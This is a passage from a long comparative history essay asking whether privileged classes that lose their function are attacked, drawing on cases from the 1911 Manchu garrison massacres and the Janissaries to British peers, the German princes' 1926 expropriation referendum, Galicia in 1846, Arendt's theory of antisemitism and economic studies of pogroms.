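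No reformer had dared to propose disbanding the banners outright, although Rhoads thinks they were plainly useless as an army by then. A new government in Japan had abolished the samurai's stipends in the 1870s, but the Qing court would have been dismissing the men who guarded its palaces.

After foreign armies occupied Beijing in 1900, the government built up a modern New Army, most of whose soldiers were Han. It retrained some bannermen for one of the army's divisions and for a new Palace Guard, but other garrisons fell behind. At Xi'an about 2,000 bannermen had received some modern training, but the garrison no longer had the 3,000 modern rifles its commander had once bought. The court set up a Banner Reorganization Office, but in October 1911 a member of the National Assembly complained that the office had done nothing in three years to reduce the differences between Manchus and Han.

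### The garrisons in 1911

The revolution began on 10 October 1911, when New Army soldiers mutinied at Wuchang, in central China. About a thousand bannermen from Jingzhou were training with the army there, and they became the revolution's first Manchu victims.

| City and date | What the bannermen did | What the revolutionaries did |
|---|---|---|
| Wuchang, 10–13 October | Offered little resistance | Killed an estimated 400 to 800 |
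| Xi'an, 22–25 October | Fought for a day | Massacred soldiers and families |
| Taiyuan, 29 October | Surrendered quickly | Killed 20 to 25 and drove out the rest |
| Hangzhou, 5 November | Surrendered under shelling | Spared nearly everyone |
| Zhenjiang, 7–9 November | Gave up their weapons by agreement | Killed 20 to 30, then evicted the rest and hunted them down |
| Fuzhou, 8–11 November | Fought for three days | Treated survivors leniently |
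| Guangzhou, 9–10 November | Cooperated with local leaders | Took over without bloodshed |
| Chengdu, 27 November | Accepted a negotiated handover | Left them alone and later disarmed them |
| Nanjing, 2–3 December | Left most of the fighting to a Han army | Massacred them and burned their quarter |
| Jingzhou, 19 November–17 December | Held out under siege | Took no reprisals after a negotiated surrender |
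| Yili, January 1912 | Fought in one part of the city | Killed only a few |

The worst massacre was at Xi'an, where probably 20,000 banner people lived. The garrison shut the gates of its quarter and fought all day with muzzle-loaders and outdated rifles. When the revolutionaries broke in on 24 October, they killed women, children and old people as well as soldiers. J. C. Keyte, a British missionary who investigated some months later, reported that the revolutionaries shot men who were kneeling to surrender. He estimated that at least 10,000 people died, including suicides. His figure is second-hand, but two New Army officers later conceded that their side had unnecessarily killed banner soldiers and their families.

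Rhoads finds no clear link between resistance and violence. The Fuzhou garrison fought hard and its survivors got medical care, while the Zhenjiang garrison handed over its weapons and suffered anyway. His cases suggest that a promise of safety helped if whoever made it could control the troops. At Guangzhou and Chengdu, the local elite negotiated the change of government. At Jingzhou, a Franciscan priest, the Japanese consul and a customs official mediated the surrender. Promises failed at Zhenjiang, where soldiers retreating from Nanjing did not know that local leaders had promised the Manchus safety, and at Nanjing, where the revolutionaries agreed to spare the Manchus but one commander's men then went on a rampage. Fuzhou is an exception, because the revolutionaries were lenient even though the ceasefire broke down.

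All of these garrisons had lived on stipends for generations, so idleness cannot explain why the people of Xi'an died and those of Guangzhou did not. It also cannot explain why almost all banner people in Beijing, the rest of north China and Manchuria escaped the violence. The revolutionaries were weak in those regions, where as many as two-thirds of all banner people lived. Idleness might still explain why revolutionaries hated the Manchus.

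### Did revolutionaries hate idlers or conquerors?

Some writers called the Manchus parasites. In 1898 the exiled reformer Liang Qichao wrote that for two centuries they had "eaten without farming and been clothed without weaving", as Rhoads quotes him. But Liang was urging the Manchus to merge with the Han, and he mentioned their idleness to show how badly they would fare if foreign powers divided up China. In 1903 the revolutionary pamphleteer Chen Tianhua complained that the Manchus just sat and lived off the Han.

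Rhoads sorts the revolutionaries' complaints about the Manchus into seven groups, and living off the Han is only part of one. Revolutionaries also called the Manchus barbarians who did not belong in China. They wanted revenge for massacres in 1645 and resented the queue, the long braid that the Qing made Han men wear. They accused the Manchus of occupying the country, favouring one another for government posts and wishing the Han ill. Rhoads drew these groups from scattered writings, so they do not show how much each complaint mattered to readers.

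Some complaints were about the power Manchus still had, rather than their idleness. In *The Revolutionary Army* (1903), the most widely circulated anti-Manchu pamphlet, Zou Rong argued that the garrisons were there to hold down the Han and not to defend the country. In his view, this service to the dynasty was what made the soldiers hateful. He also complained that Manchus had a far easier path to high office. Over the whole dynasty, banner people held 57 per cent of appointments as governor-general, the highest provincial post, although their share fell to about a third after 1851.

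Revolutionaries accused the Qing of failing to protect China from foreign powers, which was a complaint about a lost function. They mostly blamed the court rather than the unpaid relatives of banner soldiers, but those relatives suffered for it too.

The killers chose their victims by ethnicity. At Wuchang, soldiers made suspects say the number 666 and executed those who pronounced it with a Manchu accent. At Xi'an, they recognised Manchu women by their unbound feet. In Sichuan, New Army soldiers captured Duanfang, a bannerman on his way to become governor-general. They admitted he had been a fair-minded official but killed him, saying they were taking national revenge. At Nanjing, the victors massacred the Manchus even though a Han general had led the resistance and executed suspected revolutionaries.

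The historian Mary Wright thought that Manchus and Han had largely merged by the 1860s and that ethnicity was irrelevant in 1911. Rhoads rejects both claims, and the killings support him. But it is hard to separate ethnicity from privilege completely, because the banner system had helped preserve the Manchus' accent and dress by keeping them apart from their neighbours. The Chinese bannermen released by the Qianlong emperor lost their stipends but became legally Han. Their descendants were presumably much safer in 1911 than the families who had kept their privileges.

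### What happened to the stipends?

The last emperor abdicated on 12 February 1912. To end the war quickly, the revolutionaries had promised to pay him 4 million taels a year and to keep paying banner soldiers until somebody found them another livelihood. The Palace Guard, which still had its weapons and had opposed the abdication, got a specific guarantee that its size and pay would not change. At Fuzhou, where the soldiers had already surrendered, the new government gave each man one silver dollar and a peck of rice and sent him away. The leverage mechanism predicts this difference, because only the Palace Guard could still cause trouble.

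The Republic was short of money, but it paid the imperial household much of what it owed in the first years, according to Rhoads. The agreement remained largely in force until 1924, when the former emperor was forced out of his palace. Ordinary soldiers had a weaker claim because the agreement gave them no fixed sum or date. The government paid them less and less regularly and finished disbanding the banners in the mid to late 1920s, by which time it no longer needed to buy their cooperation.

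### The Janissaries

The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' standing infantry, had also lost much of their military value by the early nineteenth century. Many ran shops or practised trades while drawing army pay. But they lived in the capital and still had weapons. They had deposed and killed Osman II in 1622, and in 1807 they helped overthrow Selim III, who had been building a modern army that could have replaced them.

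Mahmud II, who became sultan the next year, spent years winning over religious leaders and securing the artillery's loyalty. In June 1826 the Janissaries mutinied against a new drill system. His gunners shelled their barracks, and his government killed thousands of Janissaries and abolished the corps.

The Janissaries' weapons protected their pay for decades, as the leverage mechanism predicts, but also gave the sultan a strong reason to destroy them. Qing emperors had no such reason to attack the banners, because nineteenth-century bannermen did not depose emperors and depended on the dynasty for their living.

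## Which privileged classes do not fit the pattern?

French nobles, Ming princes and Manchu garrisons are famous partly because so many of them died violently, which makes them a misleading sample. Suppose that 80 of 100 privileged classes lose their function, and that 20 of the 100 later fall, including 16 of those 80. A historian who studied only the 20 that fell would find that four in five had lost their function, and might blame that loss for their fall. But four in five of the survivors had lost their function too, so in this example the loss made no difference to a class's 20 per cent chance of falling.

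A fair test has to include idle classes that people left alone and working classes that people attacked.

### British peers

Tocqueville thought England's landowners were safe because they still governed. They gradually stopped from 1888, when Parliament moved most of the counties' administrative work, such as looking after main roads and asylums, from justices of the peace to elected councils. The justices were mostly landowners. Many landowners won seats on the new councils and kept doing the work for a time, but they no longer had a right to it.

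In 1909 the House of Lords, most of whose members had hereditary titles, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The government threatened to create enough new peers to outvote them, and in 1911 the Lords voted 131 to 114 to give up their veto. After that they could delay most bills for about two years, and Parliament cut the delay to about one year in 1949.

No revolt followed in Great Britain. Many peers paid heavy inheritance taxes and sold land, but so did other owners of large estates. Irish landlords lost control of county government in 1898, only ten years after English landlords did, but republicans burned more than 200 country houses in Ireland between 1919 and 1923. Many of the owners were Protestants who supported British rule, which probably put them in more danger than their idleness did.

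From 1958 governments could appoint peers for life, which gave the House a substitute for its hereditary members. The 1999 reform removed 667 hereditary peers, according to Politics.co.uk's summary *House of Lords Act 1999*. Tony Blair's government let 92 stay to avoid a rebellion by the peers, as Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving* reports. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* removed that exception. It became law on 18 March, and the last hereditary seats lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April. Parliament left the peers' titles and property alone.

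The government did not argue that these peers were idle, and its leader in the Lords accepted that the opposition relied heavily on their experience, especially on its front bench and in committees. According to the House of Lords Library, 85 hereditary peers had seats on 10 March, and 29 of them received life peerages that let them stay. Of the 16 who had served less than five years, 11 received one, compared with 18 of the 69 who had served longer. The parties were evidently not just rewarding long service. They may have picked their most active members, though recent arrivals were probably also younger.

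The end of hereditary seats in the Lords fits the leverage mechanism fairly well. Life peers could do most of the House's work, so the government could end the inherited right, but it had to make an exception for people the opposition did not want to lose. Five months after the last hereditary seats lapsed, Horne (2026) wrote in *The Challenge of Lords Reform* that the House still checks bills in more technical detail than MPs have time for. Horne, a former legal adviser to parliamentary committees, was arguing against the Labour politician Andy Burnham's proposal for wholesale reform, so he had reason to stress what the House does well. But if he is right, the House did not need hereditary members to do its job.

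### Does ceremony count as a function?

The British monarch has even less power over legislation than the Lords, but the monarchy has survived. Bagehot offered an explanation in *The English Constitution*, which describes British government in 1865 and 1866. He divided the constitution into "dignified" parts, which win people's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which govern. The monarchy was the most important dignified part, while the cabinet and the House of Commons governed. Bagehot thought most people would obey a government more readily if it acted in the name of a family they revered, so even a monarch who decided nothing would be useful.

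This might well be true, but it could also make the argument impossible to refute. Any idle class that survives has some ceremony, and a defender can always call that its function. Louis XVI and Nicholas II had plenty of ceremony too, and both were overthrown. To count ceremony as a function, a defender needs evidence of the service besides the monarchy's survival.

Moore's question, applied to monarchs, is whether anything would go wrong if they stopped performing their ceremonial duties. Germany and Ireland give these duties to presidents, and their citizens do not seem noticeably less willing to obey the law. That suggests the service is real but replaceable, so it gives a monarch legitimacy but not much leverage. It also gives little protection to a viscount with no public following.

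The First World War is a harder test, because monarchies on both sides had similar uniforms, parades and coronations. Germany and Austria-Hungary lost and became republics, while Britain, Belgium and Italy won and kept their kings. Bulgaria also lost but kept its monarchy, as its king abdicated in favour of his son. Victory was a much better predictor of a monarchy's survival than ceremony.

A prince can also keep real power and remain popular. In 2003 the Prince of Liechtenstein asked voters to strengthen his powers to dismiss the government, choose judges and veto laws. He had threatened to move to Austria if they refused, and 64 per cent agreed. Under the leverage mechanism, such a threat works only if people think they would lose something when the prince leaves.

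### German princes after 1918

Germany's ruling princes lost their function within a few weeks during the revolution of November 1918. The new state governments seized their property but did not take legal ownership of it. The constitution of 1919 guaranteed property and normally required compensation for taking it, so the princes could sue. *Fürstenenteignung*, the Deutsches Historisches Museum's chapter on posters from the dispute, notes that most judges were monarchists and ruled in the princes' favour. In 1925 the country's highest court returned land and forest worth 37 million gold marks to the former ducal family of Saxe-Coburg and Gotha. Together, the families claimed 2.6 billion marks. In the small state of Mecklenburg-Strelitz, 55 per cent of the land was in dispute.

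According to all three mechanisms, the princes should have been in great danger. They had visibly stopped ruling, nobody needed them, and they were making large claims on a country that had just been through hyperinflation. The Communists proposed expropriating them, and the Social Democrats joined the campaign. One Communist poster that the museum reproduces contrasts the former emperor's demands with the meagre pensions of disabled soldiers. The legitimacy mechanism predicts this comparison between payment and service, though the campaigners also wanted to prevent a return of the monarchy.

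About 12.5 million people signed a petition for a referendum, which took place on 20 June 1926:

| Result | Number | Share of registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| For expropriation | 14,455,181 | 36.3% |
| Against | 585,714 | 1.5% |
| Invalid or blank | 558,995 | 1.4% |
| Did not vote | about 24.2 million | 60.8% |

In Germany's 1926 referendum, expropriating the princely houses won 96 per cent of the valid votes but failed to pass. The government held that the law would change the constitution, so half of all registered voters had to support it. Opponents therefore told people to stay at home, as Deutschlandfunk's *Der Volksentscheid 1926 über die Enteignung der Fürstenhäuser scheitert* (2026) also describes. The boycott made the ballot less secret, since anyone who turned up was probably voting yes. In the east, landowners threatened farm workers who took part. Support ranged from 63 per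 cent of eligible voters in Berlin to 12.5 per cent in Lower Bavaria.

It is hard to say what most Germans wanted. The yes vote was almost 4 million larger than the two parties' combined vote at the previous national election, so hostility to the princes went well beyond the left. But if turnout had matched that election's 79 per cent or so, and all the extra voters had opposed expropriation, the yes side would have had about 46 per cent of the vote.

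Opponents of the expropriation warned that small farms, workshops and savings would be next, and avoided arguing that the princes were useful. A photograph in German History in Documents and Images' *The German National People's Party (DNVP) Demonstrates against the Proposed Expropriation* shows a protester's sign at a Berlin rally that read "Against the robbery of private property". Six years earlier, Tawney had argued that this kind of fear protected idle property.

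The states then negotiated with the families one by one. In October 1926 Prussia took about 63,000 hectares of the disputed land and left the Hohenzollerns, its former royal family, about 96,000. States generally received the palaces, which were expensive to run, while families kept forests and farmland. The families exchanged their regular payments from the public budget for lump sums. After that, most of what they had left was no longer a privilege, because they owned it under the same law as everyone else. Those with estates in eastern Germany lost them after 1945, when the Soviet occupation authorities backed a land reform that expropriated large landowners regardless of title.

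The Hohenzollerns went on disputing the ownership of thousands of works of art and other objects for decades. The German culture minister announced a final settlement in *Vermögensauseinandersetzung mit dem Haus Hohenzollern nach fast 100 Jahren endgültig beigelegt* (2025). A new foundation took over the disputed objects and keeps them in public museums. The family appoints three of the nine members of its council, too few to outvote the public authorities.

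### Galicia in 1846

In Galicia, a poor Austrian province with many Polish landlords, the lords still judged minor cases, ran prisons, and helped the state collect taxes and find recruits. Their peasants owed them unpaid labour. In February 1846 Polish nobles planned a national uprising against Austria and promised to end serfdom. Peasants in the west of the province attacked the nobles instead of joining them. They destroyed about 500 manors, including an estimated 90 per cent of those around the town of Tarnów. Most estimates of the death toll are between 1,000 and 2,000, but by one count only about 200 were nobles and most of the others worked for the estates.

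Historians disagree about how far Austrian officials were responsible. On 18 February the head of the Tarnów district, Joseph Breinl, called village headmen together and told them to disarm the insurgents, promising that their own situation would soon improve. A rumour was also going round that the lords planned to slaughter the peasants. Breinl's instruction gave peasants official permission to disarm their lords by force, but not to kill them.

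*The peasant slaughter of 1846 in the accounts of father Jan Popławski*, a study of a local priest's record of three days of the killing, reports that Austrian officials said loyal peasants had acted against a rebellion, while Polish patriots accused the officials of deliberate provocation. Even in the Polish version, the peasants already hated the nobles. According to *Peasant Revolt of 1846 in Galicia*, a review of Polish scholarship, all the major accounts before the Second World War blamed outside agitators of some kind. Austrian historians, including the future economist Ludwig von Mises, blamed Polish revolutionaries for promising the peasants emancipation.

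Later historians disagree about the authorities' role. Hans Henning Hahn writes that most scholars accept that the authorities exploited the peasants' discontent, while Alan Sked argues that the authorities did not know what was happening and were appalled. There is no good evidence for the popular story that officials paid for severed heads. The government eventually sent in troops and made peasants resume their labour dues, but it gave their leader, Jakub Szela, a medal and some land. These rewards suggest that officials were pleased with the result, but not that they had planned it.

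Galicia shows that a class does not have to be idle for people to attack it. But the lords' work mostly benefited the state, and for the peasants it often meant punishment. Szela had spent years representing his village in a dispute with its lord, and the authorities had arrested and flogged him several times. Moore would not have expected such a man to think he got a fair return for his labour. The lords had also lost their influence over the crown by plotting against it, so its local officials sided with the peasants when they attacked.

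Peasants can also rebel against lords who protect them. In 1573 around 10,000 Croatian and Slovene peasants rebelled on a frontier that nobles were still defending against the Ottomans. They were angry about one baron's cruelty, and the nobles defeated them within two weeks.

### The cases side by side

Some classes appear more than once because people treated them differently at different times or in different places.

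| Function | Attacked | Left largely alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly kept | Croatian and Slovene lords, 1573; Galician lords, 1846; Manchu garrison at Nanjing, 1853 | English landowners before 1888; Prince of Liechtenstein, 2003 |
| Partly lost | Russian nobles, 1773–75, 1905–07 and 1917; French nobles, 1789; Janissaries, 1826 | Russian nobles for most of 1775–1905 |
| Mostly lost | Ming princes at Luoyang and Xiangyang, 1641; Manchu garrisons at Xi'an and Nanjing, 1911; Irish landlords, 1919–23 | Most Ming princes before the 1640s; Manchus in Beijing and Guangzhou, 1911; British peers and monarchy; German princes after 1918 |

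The table shows that idle classes can last and that working ones can come under attack, but not how often either happens, because several of these cases are famous for how they ended and others are included as exceptions. To calculate a rate, a historian would have to list every privileged class in a region over a fixed period before checking what became of them.

Some of the entries are also debatable. Hayhoe's evidence on lords' courts would move Burgundy's nobles up a row, and Root's would move them down. Losing a seat in Parliament is an attack of a kind, though much milder than losing an estate or a life.

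### What else separates the groups?

Defeat in war separates the classes that fell from those that survived better than idleness does, but the more precise factor is whether the government could still rely on its soldiers. The Russian army was falling apart in 1917, and part of the Luoyang garrison changed sides in 1641. France had not recently lost a war in 1789, but the deputies did not dare to use the king's troops. Classes do not always lose their property after a defeat, and the German princes did not lose theirs in 1918.

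Fiscal collapse is most dangerous for people whom the state pays directly. The Ming could underpay their princes' relatives by not delivering grain, whereas cancelling a landlord's rent saves the treasury nothing. Weimar Germany was desperately short of money and still left its princes most of their forests. Its smaller states had a strong financial reason to take the land, but judges and voters blocked them.

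Openness to newcomers explains much less. Britain gave peerages to successful businessmen, but France also ennobled commoners up to 1789, and people resented the new nobles more than the old ones. The German ruling houses, among the most exclusive families in Europe, kept much of their land. Britain's advantage may have been that a new peer kept paying the same taxes as his neighbours.

British peers made concessions in time, giving up their veto in 1911 and most of their seats in 1999. Many of them sold land, but the state never expropriated their estates. Galicia's nobles offered to end serfdom only when they needed peasants to fight for them. But historians tend to call a concession timely only after it has worked. Many French nobles offered to give up their tax exemptions in the spring of 1789, before the attacks on the châteaux, but the offer did not save them. They had said much less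 about their seigneurial dues, which the peasants refused to pay that summer.

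## Is wealth without a visible function a general cause of political hatred?

Nobles, princes and banner soldiers all had legal privileges that somebody had to pay for. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), thought Tocqueville had discovered a more general rule. She used it to explain why hatred of Jews in Europe was worst after Jewish financiers had lost their public role. If she was right, a group can be in danger even if it has no special rights and costs its neighbours nothing.

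### From court bankers to "useless wealth"

Arendt believed that people put up with power, even oppressive power, because they sense that it keeps some kind of order. She wrote that "wealth without visible function is much more intolerable" than oppression or exploitation, because people see no such reason to put up with wealth that comes without power.

Tocqueville's peasants resented paying dues to a lord who did nothing for them, but Arendt's version doesn't require anyone to pay anything. She thought rich people who exploit nobody are more likely to be hated, because exploiters at least have a relationship with the people they exploit. The legitimacy mechanism, in which people compare what they pay with what they get, therefore explains only part of her claim.

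Hannah Arendt described four stages in the history of Jews in western and central Europe. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a few court Jews managed princes' finances and received personal privileges in return. After the French Revolution, governments needed more credit than these individuals could supply, so prominent Jewish bankers raised it from wealthy Jewish families. Governments extended the bankers' privileges to this larger group and eventually gave all Jews legal equality. Late in the nineteenth century, other businessmen who wanted state support for overseas expansion took over much of the state's business. Arendt argued that by the First World War Jews no longer had a common public role, and that other Europeans hated them for their "useless wealth" and despised them for having no power.

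Her evidence is mostly about timing. The Dreyfus affair began in 1894, when a French court martial wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason. By then, Jews had almost disappeared from important positions in France. Austrian antisemitism became violent after the fall of the monarchy in 1918 had deprived Jews of much of their influence. By the time Hitler took power, few Jews remained in the German banks, where they had held key positions for more than a century.

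But Austria had also just lost a war and an empire, which could have made antisemitism worse whatever Jewish bankers were doing. Arendt also dated the first antisemitic parties to the 1870s and 1880s, and the start of imperialism, which cost Jewish bankers their position, to around 1884. Organised antisemitism had therefore begun before most of the loss that she thought made it worse. It is also doubtful that many people knew who arranged government loans, so the public might not have noticed when Jewish bankers stopped doing it.

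Arendt mainly wanted to refute the common belief that people hate a group because it is powerful. She did not say that the loss of function caused the Holocaust, and she called the decline of European Jewry "merely the atmosphere" in which later events took place. She also thought the nobles' loss of power could not by itself explain the French Revolution.

### Does the theory blame the victims?

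Arendt argued that an ideology has to persuade large numbers of people, so its victims cannot be arbitrary. She therefore looked for part of the explanation for antisemitism in what Jews had done for European states. Leon Wieseltier, in The New Republic's *Understanding Anti-Semitism*, accused her of blaming the victim. He thought the explanation lay in the history of Germany, France and Russia, and that antisemites hated Jews before they looked at anything Jews did. He noted that between the wars, antisemitism in German universities was strongest in those that had no Jews.

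Sznaider (2010), in *Hannah Arendt and the Sociology of Antisemitism*, defends Arendt. He reports that the historian Bernard Wasserstein attacked her for citing Walter Frank, a Nazi historian, but replies that she knew what Frank was and cited him deliberately. In Sznaider's reading, she wanted to treat Jews as people who acted in European politics, and did not mean that they deserved what happened to them. This is a reasonable answer to the moral charge, since explaining why attackers chose a group doesn't excuse them, but it doesn't show that her explanation is correct.

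Some evidence suggests the hatred was much older than the bankers' decline. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Joachim Voth found that German towns where people had attacked Jews in 1348 were more antisemitic than other towns between the world wars. Jews had no state banking role to lose in 1348. An old prejudice could also explain why antisemites did not choose their victims at random.

Most of the victims were not rich, either. The Nazis murdered far more Jews from Poland and the Soviet Union than from Germany, and few of them had any connection to state finance. Arendt could reply that antisemites built their ideology around bankers and then applied it to all Jews. But then a Jewish shoemaker's work did not protect him, even though his neighbours could see it and needed it.

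### When Protestants began to lend money

Economists have tested a related idea, that a minority is safer while it does work that the majority cannot do for itself. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, studied what happened in German towns when Jewish moneylenders began to face competition. The Catholic Church banned Christians from lending at interest but tolerated Jewish lenders. After the Reformation began in 1517, Protestant rulers were more willing to let Christians lend, while the Church reaffirmed its ban.

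Becker and Pascali recorded whether people had killed or expelled Jews in each of 1,298 towns in each century from 1300 to 1700. They found such attacks in 13 per cent of cases, counting each town once per century. After the Reformation, the likelihood of an attack rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant towns relative to Catholic ones. Before 1500, attacks had been more common in the Catholic group, and the trends in the two groups had not already been diverging.

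The relative increase occurred only in towns where Jews had been lending money before the Reformation, about a quarter of the sample. Martin Luther, who began the Reformation, also wrote a violent pamphlet against Jews and wanted rulers to expel them whatever work they did. If his influence alone explained the increase, other Protestant towns should have become more dangerous for Jews too. But he also singled out moneylending, and his readers may have been angriest where they knew Jewish lenders.

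Becker and Pascali also looked for hostility in print, using a computer program to classify the titles of 88,457 books published in German towns between 1450 and 1600. The share with anti-Jewish titles rose by about 0.3 percentage points in Protestant towns relative to Catholic ones, a large change given that the average share was 0.3 per cent.

The leverage mechanism fits these results well, since Protestants had less to lose by driving out Jewish lenders once they could borrow from each other. Arendt's idea fits less well, because the Jewish lenders had not become idle and their new competitors could gain by getting rid of them. People who live on their wealth without working don't compete with anyone for customers, so they don't give anyone that motive.

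### Pogroms against people whom others needed

The Russian Empire is a harder case for Arendt, because the Jews there were mostly poor and many did work that their neighbours relied on. The law confined most of them to the Pale of Settlement, a region in the west of the empire, and kept them out of farming in most of that region. In 1897 they were 11 per cent of the Pale's population but 92 per cent of its grain traders and 37 per cent of its moneylenders.

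Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, divided the Pale of Settlement into 576 squares and recorded every known pogrom from 1800 to 1927. In an average year, a square had a 0.5 per cent chance of a pogrom. Bad harvests did not raise that chance in politically stable times, even during the famine of 1891. During turmoil, such as a lost war, a revolution or the murder of a tsar, a local crop failure raised the chance by 2.9 percentage points.

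The risk also depended on what local Jews did for a living. When a local crop failed during political turmoil and high grain prices, the estimated chance of a pogrom was 12.5 per cent if Jews did all the local moneylending and grain trading. It was zero if they did none of the moneylending and only 18 per cent of the grain trading. Jews who traded in other goods did not face this extra risk. If crowds had simply blamed Jews for every misfortune, their occupations should not have mattered so much.

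Grosfeld and her colleagues think the violence began when lenders stopped helping. After a bad harvest, a lender would normally postpone or forgive a peasant's debt to keep him as a customer. During a political crisis, the lender could not count on doing business with the peasant again, so he wanted his money immediately. Peasants couldn't pay, and they attacked because they expected lenders to demand repayment.

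This partly supports the idea that people turn on those who keep their claims but stop providing a service. Lenders had in effect insured peasants against bad harvests, and they withdrew this help when peasants most needed it. But this happened within months, and the lenders were neither idle nor especially rich. Being needed did not protect them either, since the danger was greatest where peasants depended most on Jewish lenders.

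Grosfeld and her colleagues could not assign occupations at random, so Jews might have become lenders mainly in places that were already hostile. To test for this, they compared neighbouring squares and accounted for earlier violence and local antisemitic publishing, and the results held. They do not deny that antisemitism was widespread, and many attackers believed the old lie that Jews murdered Christian children.

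### Ports that stayed peaceful after their trade had gone

*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) models when trade protects a minority. The model has locals and outsiders, who can leave more easily. It predicts peace if the outsiders supply something locals cannot easily copy or seize, and if the locals share in the profits.

A hypothetical trader shows why each condition matters. He owns goods worth 50, and his business is worth 4 a year to a strong neighbour. If money earns 5 per cent, that income is worth 80 today, so the neighbour would lose 30 by robbing him and driving him away. If a local merchant can offer the neighbour 3 a year instead, driving out the trader costs the neighbour only 1 a year, worth 20 today, and robbing him brings a profit of 30. Robbery also pays if the trader keeps all the gains from trade, because the neighbour then has no income to lose. However,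 the neighbour has little to steal if most of the trader's wealth consists of contacts overseas.

In this example, a rich person without a function is a trader whose business is worth nothing to anyone else. The neighbour can gain 50 by robbing him and can see this without hating him.

Jha tested the idea in South Asia. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslim traders had an advantage in Indian Ocean trade because the pilgrimage to Mecca connected them with distant markets that Hindus could not easily reach. Any Muslim could enter the trade, so competition passed some of the profits on to Hindus. Towns that had been medieval trading ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns between 1850 and 1950, and about half as prone between 1950 and 1995.

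To test whether Muslim traders had simply settled where people were already tolerant, Jha looked at towns that became ports because the medieval coastline sheltered ships there, and found a similar reduction in riots. He also found that the ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than similar towns, two conditions that people usually expect to make violence more likely.

By 1850, Europeans had been disrupting Muslim dominance of the trade for two centuries, and some harbours had silted up. Jha thinks Muslims in these towns stayed safer because the trade had left behind organisations, habits of trust and a division of work between Hindus and Muslims. A simple reading of Arendt or Tocqueville would instead predict that they became more exposed once their special function ended. A group can therefore stay safe after losing its original function if it has built other ties with its neighbours.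 Most of these Muslims were not living on inherited trading fortunes, though, so the ports do not test what happens to idle wealth.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) tested whether people dislike unearned advantages. They put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. Everyone won or lost money by betting, but two players in each group also received extra money just because their surnames came first in the alphabet. The favoured players finished with about £11 on average and the others with about £6.

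Each player could then pay to destroy other players' money anonymously, at a price of between 2p and 25p for every pound destroyed. Nobody could gain money this way, but 62.5 per cent of players did it, and the average player lost almost half their earnings. Players were about as likely to destroy money when the price was high as when it was low.

The players without gifts destroyed more gift money than betting winnings. For each extra pound another player had received as a gift, they destroyed about one pound more. But the players with gifts were also the richest, and Zizzo and Oswald acknowledge that their design cannot cleanly separate dislike of undeserved money from dislike of inequality. A related experiment, Zizzo (2004), *Inequality and Procedural Fairness in a Money-Burning and Stealing Experiment*, found that players' behaviour depended on whether somebody's advantage was undeserved,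 not just on who had more.

The favoured players destroyed money too, perhaps because they expected the others to attack them, so resentment of the rich is only part of the explanation. In other games of this kind, players have destroyed more when they were ahead, and this pattern reversed when the instructions described the same choice as creating money.

### Undeserved wealth, useless wealth and organised attack

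The players in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment differed only in how they got their money, and none of them did anything useful for the others. The experiment is therefore about merit and does not test Arendt's claim about function. People often have merit without usefulness, or the reverse. A retired soldier may have earned his pension although he no longer defends anyone, and an heir may govern a district well without having done anything to earn the position.

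A better experiment would give one player a gift and have that player protect the others from random losses. Halfway through, the computer would take over the protection and the player would keep the gift. If the legitimacy mechanism is right, the others should then destroy more of that player's money than if the player had kept protecting them. Testing Arendt's broader version would require a gift that costs the other players nothing.

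People also disagree about how much luck should count. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, had Americans and Norwegians decide how to divide money between other people, whose earnings came from either luck or better work. People in both countries accepted more inequality when it came from better work, but Americans accepted more than Norwegians did. The same inherited fortune could therefore cause more resentment in one country than in another.

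Resentment alone is also not enough to produce an organised attack. A player in a laboratory experiment can pay a few pence to destroy a stranger's money without fear of punishment. A political movement needs leaders, a story that identifies the enemy, and some reason to think that the police or army will not stop it. Germany's former princes kept much of their property despite the huge vote against them in 1926. Seven years later the Nazis controlled the state and had an ideology that made Jews the enemy, so they began persecuting German Jews, most of whom were much poorer than the princes.

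Arendt's claim therefore holds only in a limited form. Many people dislike unearned advantages, and fewer people have a reason to defend a rich group that nobody needs. The evidence does not show that useless wealth generally attracts more hatred than useful wealth or power. In the Russian Empire, the people in most danger were middlemen their neighbours could not easily do without.

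## Do idle elites decay from within?

Rebels, legislators and finance ministers ended most of the privileges described so far. But in a passage from 1900 quoted in *Elitismo y democracia*, the Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto wrote that aristocracies have almost never perished through their adversaries' attacks alone, because they also brought about their own destruction. If he was right, a class can become too weak to survive before anyone hates it.

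### Four generations from founder to ruin

Ibn Khaldun, a North African judge and courtier who had served several unstable dynasties, set out an early theory of this kind in *The Muqaddimah* (written in 1377; abridged English edition, 1967). His central idea is *asabiyya*, which the Schumacher Center for a New Economics translates as solidarity or group feeling. Desert tribes have no walls or police, so their members have to defend one another. A tribe that does this well can conquer a rich, settled state whose people no longer fight for each other.

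Then the conquerors settle down. The founder of a ruling house knows what it took to win his position and keeps the habits that won it. His son learns from him in person, but the grandson only imitates his elders. The great-grandson thinks people owe him respect because of his birth, and he despises the followers who put his family in power. Those followers then transfer their loyalty to someone else.

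Ibn Khaldun made a similar argument about whole dynasties, which he expected to last about three generations of forty years each. In his account, luxury weakens the army and the treasury together. The ruler stops sharing power with his kinsmen and hires outsiders to protect him from them. He raises taxes to pay for these soldiers and his court, but heavier taxes discourage people from working. An old dynasty therefore collects less revenue from heavy taxes than it did from light taxes when it was young.

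In Ibn Khaldun's account, the people who matter most are the ruler's own kin and soldiers, whereas Tocqueville was concerned with taxpayers. A dynasty could fall as Ibn Khaldun describes even if its taxpayers had no opinion of it. The Ming princes look like his fourth generation, but an emperor had disarmed them, so luxury can't be the only cause of their weakness.

### When the work stops mattering

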